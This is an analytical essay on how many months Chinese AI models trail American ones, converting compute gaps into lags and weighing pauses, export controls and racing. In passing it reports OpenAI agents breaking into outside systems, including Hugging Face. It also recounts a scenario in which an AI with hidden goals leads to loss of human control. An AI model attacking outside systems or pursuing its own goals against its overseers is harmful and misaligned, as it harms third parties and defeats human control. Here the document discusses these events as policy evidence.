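The simplest way of converting compute into time turns Rhodium's 2027 gaps, 12-fold under strict enforcement and 7-fold with rentals, into US leads of about 18.5 and 14.5 months. The choice between strict enforcement and rentals therefore changes China's capability lag that year by about four months.

The method treats the follower as a copy of the leader at an earlier date. Suppose the compute in the leader's training runs grows fivefold a year. A year ago the leader used a fifth of what it uses now, and two years ago a twenty-fifth. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute today is therefore one year behind. In general:

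Lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth of frontier training compute)

McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 times a year covers the period from 2018 onward. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The table gives the lag in months at both rates and at a slower one.

| Compute gap | Growth of 4.2 | Growth of 5 | Growth of 2.5 |
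|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (OpenAI and ByteDance's Seed) | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| 6 (top five developers, low estimate) | 15 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 (top five developers, central estimate) | 19 | 17 | 30 |
| 18 (top five developers, high estimate) | 24 | 22 | 38 |

The last column assumes that training compute grows only as fast as sales of AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates are growing 2.5 times a year. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers have been training for longer. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile at about nine months, a limit it thinks developers will reach around 2027. The leading developers have also been taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once that share is large, growth in their compute will depend more directly on total chip production. The same compute gap would then mean a longer lag, though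 the full effect would take a couple of years to appear because the formula uses the leader's past growth.

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, large errors in the gap produce much smaller errors in the lag. A threefold error changes the lag by eight months if compute grows fivefold a year, or by nine months if it grows 4.2-fold. If American companies add a quarter less compute in 2027 than expected, the lag shortens by one month. If Chinese companies lose all their rented chips, it lengthens by three months. But the eight-month change from a threefold error is about as long as the entire lag in most recent measurements.

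### Lags measured in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own set of benchmarks, some of them unpublished. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall and four months in cyber.

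Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of under two months on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but about five months on a preliminary ECI score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in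 *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

Two later measurements also disagree. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

| Chinese model | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
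| Best at each date since 2023 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, using release dates | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| Kimi K3, July | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July | scaling01, preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, October | Epoch AI, cyber only | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | Raschka | 3 |

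The models in the 2026 rows are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. If Chinese developers are keeping better models to themselves, as Anthropic says they have begun to do, the true lag is shorter. The lag may also be narrowing. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

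### Why scores and months disagree

Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). A small difference in scores can still correspond to a lag of many months.

The same capability gap can produce a large or small difference in scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. CAISI's method gives each model a capability level and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, a lead of 43 points, but it can lead by at most 3 points on a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of the time. The actual results show a similar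 pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent to DeepSeek's 97 on a mathematics contest, and 78 to 44 on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

Converting points into months also requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 ECI points, or four months. At the frontier's average pace since late 2024, 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The lag was shorter because the leading models had been improving faster than that average.

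In an extreme case from December, the Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, with no Chinese model in the top ten. Raschka put the same Kimi model about three months behind that week.

Release dates distort the measured lag too. The lag drops on the day a Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one does. American companies also use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model by February 24, but the public didn't get Fable 5, which scores about the same, until June. A future Chinese model with similar scores will look three and a half months closer if the lag is measured from June instead of February.

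Most published lags are backward-looking, measuring how long ago American models were as good as today's best Chinese one. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3.

### Why the lag is shorter than the formula gives

The formula gives OpenAI a lead of 12 months over Seed and 29 months over DeepSeek, which has about 1/51 as much compute as OpenAI. Applied in reverse, the formula converts measured lags of four to eight months into compute gaps of only 1.7 to 2.9 times.

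One reason is that the simple formula treats methods as if they aged along with compute. A Chinese developer with last year's American compute supposedly also has last year's American methods. In reality it can read this year's papers. If better methods multiply what a given amount of compute can do by a every year, and Chinese developers learn each method d years late, the formula becomes:

Lag in years = (ln(compute gap) + d × ln(a)) ÷ (ln(growth of training compute) + ln(a))

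With fivefold growth in compute and an assumed threefold yearly gain from methods, the lag in months is:

| Compute gap | Methods as old as the compute | Methods six months late | Methods shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Shared methods could therefore account for up to five months of the difference between OpenAI and Seed. The threefold gain is a guess, but a reasonable one. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, released less than two years after GPT-4, scored 14 points higher with a fifth of the training compute. Even if their scores had been equal, the reduction in compute would amount to a gain of about 2.4 times a year. Some of the gain came from having the model reason at length before answering, which shifts computation from training to use.

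The same data show how loosely scores follow training compute:

| Model | Developer's country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

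Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 to get the same score. This is good evidence that efficiency can cancel a large compute gap, but not that Chinese developers are especially efficient, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did about as well with a similar amount of compute to DeepSeek-R1. Chinese developers do contribute their own methods, including one from Moonshot that matched earlier performance with 20 percent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. By the simple formula, that saving is worth less than two months, and American developers can use the method too.

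The effect of distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is harder to estimate, though there is plenty of evidence that it happens. Anthropic describes Chinese developers using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who called this a shortcut around building one's own data. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and finds it closest to the frontier in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how the model behaves. Copied outputs should help most at that stage.

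It is unclear how many months distillation saves. scaling01 looked for a jump in Chinese progress and found that it had outpaced American progress since about the autumn of 2025, but considered this a poor measurement. Chinese progress may have been faster because catching up is easier than leading. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability from capability that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models. They call distillation's influence only "plausibly significant".

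American companies also spend much of their compute on serving users, so the formula should not use the national gap. Comparing OpenAI with Seed instead of the US with China lowers the gap from 8.1x to 5.1x and the lag from 16 months to 12. If OpenAI spent half of its compute on research and Seed spent 80 percent, the lag would fall by another three and a half months. OpenAI's share is an estimate, but the 80 percent is hypothetical because no comparable figure exists for Seed.

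The evidence is clearest on narrow benchmarks. V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding but scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models score close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it well below the newest American models.

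Part of the difference between the predicted and measured lags is not real, because Chinese models are further behind than the popular rankings suggest. But CAISI measured a lag of eight months, using tests it had fixed in advance, and that is still shorter than the 12 months the formula gives for the Chinese developer with the most compute.

### Heim's argument that matching models is not enough

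In April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, predicted that China would probably match American models that year. In a commentary for ChinaTalk, republished as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he argued that this would matter less than people thought. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute can concentrate it on one training run, he argued, but it will run fewer experiments, support fewer frontier companies and deploy fewer AI "employees".

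The prediction about models was too favourable to China. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI, and the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data scored 145. Kimi K3 came closer seven months later, but only on some tests.

Heim's point about the number of companies has not held up well either. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each had a claim to the best Chinese model between April and July 2026, which is about as many contenders as there are at the American frontier. Experiments are harder to judge from outside. Chinese executives do complain that a compute shortage holds back their models, as Heim would expect. The gap in model size may also be reopening, as Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 says that several American developers are working on models of about 10 trillion.

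Heim looks mostly right about deployment. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Low prices explain some of the gap, so revenue understates how much people use Chinese models. But these models are not always cheap to run. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second to Fable 5 on a test of office work, but the model took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

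Heim largely did not account for foreigners supplying the chips. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Such products spread Chinese models but do not increase the number of AI workers that China itself can run.

### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that American policy could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In that scenario, China gets nothing like the models American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The claim rests on several assumptions:

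- The United States and its allies stop most chip smuggling and the renting of restricted chips abroad, and close the gaps in their controls on chipmaking equipment.
- Governments and developers disrupt distillation.
- Chinese chipmakers stay years behind.
- More compute produces better methods as well as bigger models.

Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Under the simple formula, an 11-fold gap translates to a lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. The bottom of the range corresponds to a 5-fold gap and the top to a 25-fold gap.

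The simple formula already predicts a lead of a year or more today, but nobody measures a lead that long. Anthropic's claim therefore depends on stopping most of what now shortens the lag. Controls on chips and distillation would not keep Chinese researchers from reading published work. If those researchers learned every method immediately, an 11-fold compute gap would mean a lag of only 10 or 11 months. A lead of about a year looks achievable on Anthropic's assumptions, but two years would require more than double the compute gap that Rhodium expects in 2027 under strict enforcement.

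Others dispute the assumptions. Analysts who credit Chinese efficiency, such as those Osmonbekov interviewed, would expect a crackdown on distillation to have less effect. Jensen Huang objects that export controls speed up China's own chip industry. Heim supports them but thinks they affect a whole industry more than any single training run, which implies a bigger lead in deployment than in models.

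Kimi K3 came out two months after Anthropic's paper and made a long lead look less likely. It does not refute Anthropic's claim, because the claim depends on policies that Washington had not yet adopted. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was already blaming distillation for China's progress the week the paper came out. The November rule on remote access is one of the changes Anthropic wanted, but it is too recent to have affected any measured lag.

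### If AI does the research

Anthropic expects compute to matter more as models do more of the work of building their successors. A country short of chips can now partly compensate with good researchers, but once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers will also depend on chips. 祁 suggests that this may already be one reason American models have pulled ahead again. The timing makes that hard to test, because Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October. The Kimi model now in twelfth place was fourth on the old version.

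In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold larger workforce speeds up progress only 25-fold without more compute, which also suggests that chips are the bottleneck. However, Chinese developers could narrow an American lead by using American models in their own research, along with capable models of their own. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful in almost any experiment.

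The lag in months could shrink even if automation widens the gap in capability. The table above converts a compute gap of 10, with fully shared methods, to a lag of 10 months. In an invented example, an American developer with that lead automates its research and improves its methods tenfold in a year without publishing them, while its Chinese competitor manages fivefold. The American lead in effective compute (compute multiplied by how well each developer uses it) doubles to 20. But with its growth in compute included, the American developer's effective compute has grown 50-fold that year, so it passed the Chinese developer's year-end level only about nine months earlier. Mowshowitz made a similar point in July, writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

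## What the forecasts imply for racing or slowing down

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Dan Wang give similar estimates of the American lead but different advice. In October 2026 Sullivan estimated the lead at about six months and warned against protecting it at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later, in Freedom Frequency, Wang estimated it at six to nine months and urged Americans to settle their fears about AI and pull ahead.

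A forecast of the gap between the US and China can support either racing or slowing down, because the choice also depends on what would be lost by being cautious, whether the gap will shrink, and how much it matters to be first.

### The lead as room for caution

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the United States can easily afford safety rules:

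1. The United States has 10 times as much compute as China.
2. That is worth a lead of one to two years.
3. The rules under discussion, mostly on testing and disclosure, would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model.
4. American developers could therefore still train models about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times.

The first two steps depend on compute. The third rests on a rough estimate that safety tests would cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train GPT-6. Alexander raised the estimate tenfold after people at AI companies pointed to the cost of staff and delays.

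The simple lag formula, with training compute growing fivefold a year, implies that going from 10 to 9.8 sets the United States back about five days. The conclusion holds even if the lead is six months rather than one to two years. It would fail if the rules were much more expensive. Alexander considers the possibility of ten rules that each cost 10 percent. Together they would cause a delay of about seven months, as much as the whole lead in many measurements.

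Alexander replies that chip exports matter far more than the safety rules, because they could cut the American advantage in compute to about twofold. That figure comes from the Institute for Progress and covers only the compute each country obtains in 2026. If the United States started with 10 units and China with 1, and they added 10 and 5 respectively, the United States would have 3.3 times as much compute in total. Exports would then shorten the American lead by about eight months, which is still some fifty times as much as the safety rules would.

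Parrack defends a more demanding policy, a cap on the compute that American developers spend on research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the estimate implies that a laboratory needs about four times the compute to double its research speed.

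If the American laboratory limited its research to twice its competitor's compute, it would still do research 1.4 times as fast and could use the other 43 percent of its compute for safety and security. But that share depends heavily on the estimate that it has 3.5 times its competitor's compute. Pilz and Khan's interval for the gap between OpenAI and ByteDance's Seed is 2.6 to 10 times, so the spare share could be anywhere from 23 to 80 percent.

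Parrack also makes two arguments that don't depend on the compute gap. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be slower. And a lead is worth little if China can steal the finished models, and American laboratories are not on track to prevent that.

### The lead as an advantage to use before it shrinks

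The argument for hurrying starts from the same gap:

1. The United States has several times as much compute as China, and better models.
2. The gap will shrink as China makes more chips and finds ways around the controls.
3. Whoever builds transformative AI first will gain a lasting advantage.
4. The United States should therefore move as fast as it can while it is ahead.

Few people defend all four steps in this form. House Speaker Mike Johnson came close in September 2026, when he said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Anthropic wrote in May that 2026 might be the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and that the chance to lock in a lead might not last. But it wanted the US government to use the time to tighten controls, and did not recommend cutting back on safety.

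Only the second step depends on compute forecasts. In three of Rhodium Group's four scenarios, the gap narrows between 2027 and 2030. In the fourth, with strict enforcement and weak Chinese chip output, it grows from 12 to 17, so waiting would leave the United States with a larger advantage.

The third step depends on what happens once AI systems can build their successors without human help, which Rhodium calls full recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months could become decisive if progress then accelerates sharply, but the follower has time to catch up if the effects arrive gradually. Rhodium considers how quickly the effects arrive the fundamental question in the debate, and it cannot be answered from estimates of chips or spending.

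Anthropic also argues that a close race is itself dangerous, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. Its evidence is mostly about Chinese practice, such as the fact that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. This shows a difference in standards, but not that competition caused it.

The events of 2026 count somewhat against a strong version of this claim. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, when Chinese models were about half a year behind. But OpenAI did so after its agents had broken into outside systems, so the example shows only that a company can stop under competitive pressure after a bad enough scare.

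### How long a pause a lead can cover

In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers find signs that the leading American developer's newest system has goals of its own. An oversight committee must decide whether to stop using the system while the Chinese project is only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee keeps using it, partly out of fear of China, and humans lose control of AI. In the other, the committee slows down, and the US government moves much of the other American companies' compute to the leading developer to keep it ahead.

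The second ending depends on US compute that was not concentrated in one company. The United States had a fivefold advantage, but its leading company had at most a twofold advantage. A national gap is therefore a poor guide to how long one company can pause, unless the government is willing to pool other companies' compute.

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the lead matters:

Lead left = lead at the start − length of the pause × China's speed

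A speed of 1 means China keeps advancing as fast as the United States did when it made the same progress. The three leads below are roughly today's measured lag, the lead the formula gives for OpenAI and Seed, and the lead it gives for a tenfold compute gap when training compute grows 4.2 times a year.

| Lead at the start | 3-month pause | 6-month pause | 6-month pause, China at half speed | 6-month pause, China at 1.5 times speed |
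|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 0 | 3 | China 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 19 months | 16 | 13 | 16 | 10 |

Chinese developers might progress more slowly during an American pause, because they would have fewer new American models and papers to learn from. They might also progress faster, since using known methods is easier than discovering new ones. Nobody has measured either effect during a real pause.

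The measured lag may also be the wrong starting point, because it shows how long China took to match past American models, while a pause depends on how long China will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 projects that China will take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which would put the United States near the second row of the table. Better models that American companies have not released would add to the lead. If China stole the leading model, the lead would be zero in every row.

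A partial slowdown uses up the lead more slowly than a full pause. If the United States worked at half speed and China did not slow down, a 6-month lead would last a year and a 19-month lead would last just over three years.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants more time than most of these leads could provide. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet.

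Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into proposals for legislation. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh reports that, for the last of these, Amodei would rather have an agency block models that are too capable for their safeguards than cap research compute.

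The steps so far are small compared with the lead. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead if Anthropic were the only American developer at the frontier and did nothing useful in the meantime. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. A company that had one such wait a year and stopped all research during it would lose two to three months of progress annually. The actual loss should be smaller, since its researchers could keep working with older models.

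If the United States takes an extra year and China does not slow down, the US lead shrinks by 12 months. That would erase a 12-month lead, or put the United States six months behind if it started six months ahead. An extra two years would eliminate even the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range for 2028.

Rhodium therefore concludes that the argument of Anthropic and its allies implies the United States can pace itself only if it slows China down too. Amodei's plan combines coordination with China on safety and continued export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but that he says the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Rhodium's reading is therefore too strong for a delay of a few weeks, but it fits the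 extra year or two.

Controls alone would probably not make up for that year. By the lag formula, strict enforcement in 2027 adds about four months to the US lead, compared with letting Chinese companies rent American chips. The rest would have to come from the existing lead or from Chinese restraint. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary by Hal Brands, makes reciprocal restraint a condition of slowing down.

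Getting that restraint may be hard while Washington is cutting China's access to chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, objects that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic expects instead that a large American advantage would make Beijing more willing to negotiate. Both predictions about Chinese politics have little evidence behind them.

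IFP proposes conditional pacing, which would use up less of the lead. The government would define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute to safety research or to spreading existing AI through the economy. IFP also wants tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation to give the United States more time to manage the risks.

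### Huang's case against tighter controls

Jensen Huang wants the United States to lead as well, but thinks selling chips helps it lead. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee on December 3 that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. According to Rhodium, Huang and his allies argue more broadly that tighter controls speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. They also play down recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. On that view, a temporary lead is less valuable and long-term market share is more valuable.

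On compute, this argument depends on the claim that Chinese chip output responds strongly to American policy. If it does, a wider gap between the two countries today leads to a narrower one later.

After Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad in November, Tencent considered moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. The episode shows that dependence on American chips had given Washington real influence over Chinese companies. It also gives some support to the view that using this influence encourages them to become less dependent.

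The evidence against it is stronger so far. Beijing launched its major chip programmes before the export controls, and it kept most of the H200s out of the mainland after Washington approved them. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a hyperscaler in China who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, though the remark deserves some caution because the executive's company would benefit from those imports.

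Alexander points out that anyone who thinks the United States should keep its lead modest, so as not to alarm Beijing into a crash programme, cannot consistently object that safety rules would shrink that lead.

### Why the date of transformative AI matters

Anthropic expects transformative AI, meaning systems capable enough to reshape the economy and the military balance, to arrive by 2028. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated AI research by then. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has a simple forecasting model in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The economy could take some years to transform after AI research is automated, so METR's date is compatible with a transformation in the mid-2030s.

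A later date would also make sense if automation speeds up progress less than the companies expect. IFP notes that data shortages could limit the gains and that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

If the decisive period is 2027 or 2028, most of the chips that matter already exist or are on order. New Chinese factories would come too late to affect the gap, which would depend mainly on existing stocks, American purchases, and access to foreign chips. Strict enforcement would bring its full benefit before China could respond, so Huang's argument would be weak. A long pause would do the most damage in this case, because there would be no time to rebuild a lost lead.

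Today's chips will be obsolete by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment. It thinks the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 or last beyond 2035, depending on enforcement. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s, when China's electricity supply would also matter more.

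If the date is later, Huang's concern about Chinese self-reliance matters much more, and controls on chipmaking equipment become much more important relative to controls on chips. A three-month pause in 2027 would hardly affect who leads in 2035, because both countries would have replaced their models and chips several times by then. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has less reason either to fear a short pause or to want one now.

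This makes it risky to combine arguments that assume different dates. The room for caution that Alexander describes lasts until China solves its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s. Bernstein's forecast of parity by 2035 is no reason to hurry if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and a twelvefold gap in 2027 is little reassurance if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035.

### How published gaps may affect behaviour

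Advocates clearly use these forecasts. Alexander builds his case on the Institute for Progress's figures, and Anthropic cites an elevenfold compute gap to support tighter controls. It is much harder to show that anyone changed their mind because of the forecasts. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access to chips, so support for tighter controls was already broad before most of the year's forecasts came out.

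Chinese officials pay attention to the American debate. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Qi reports that a few days later, Chinese experts told the Global Times that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't both want to contain China. The newspaper is state-owned, so these reports are better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what its planners believe.

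A large published gap might lead China to invest more, but this is conjecture. Alexander mentions the idea that domestic chipmaking is something like Beijing's fifth national priority and that a big enough American lead could move it to first. China has been spending more on chips and data centres, but export controls, commercial demand and a self-reliance policy more than a decade old could all explain the increase even if the forecasts had no effect.

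The risk of overconfidence is also conjecture, but the pause calculation shows the harm it could do. Officials who took a tenfold compute gap to mean a 19-month lead might approve a six-month pause and expect to have 13 months left. If the measured lag of six months were correct, the pause would use up the whole lead. A company could just as easily underestimate the lead. After reading a headline that says China has caught up, based on a test of front-end coding, it might decide it has no time for a two-week safety check.
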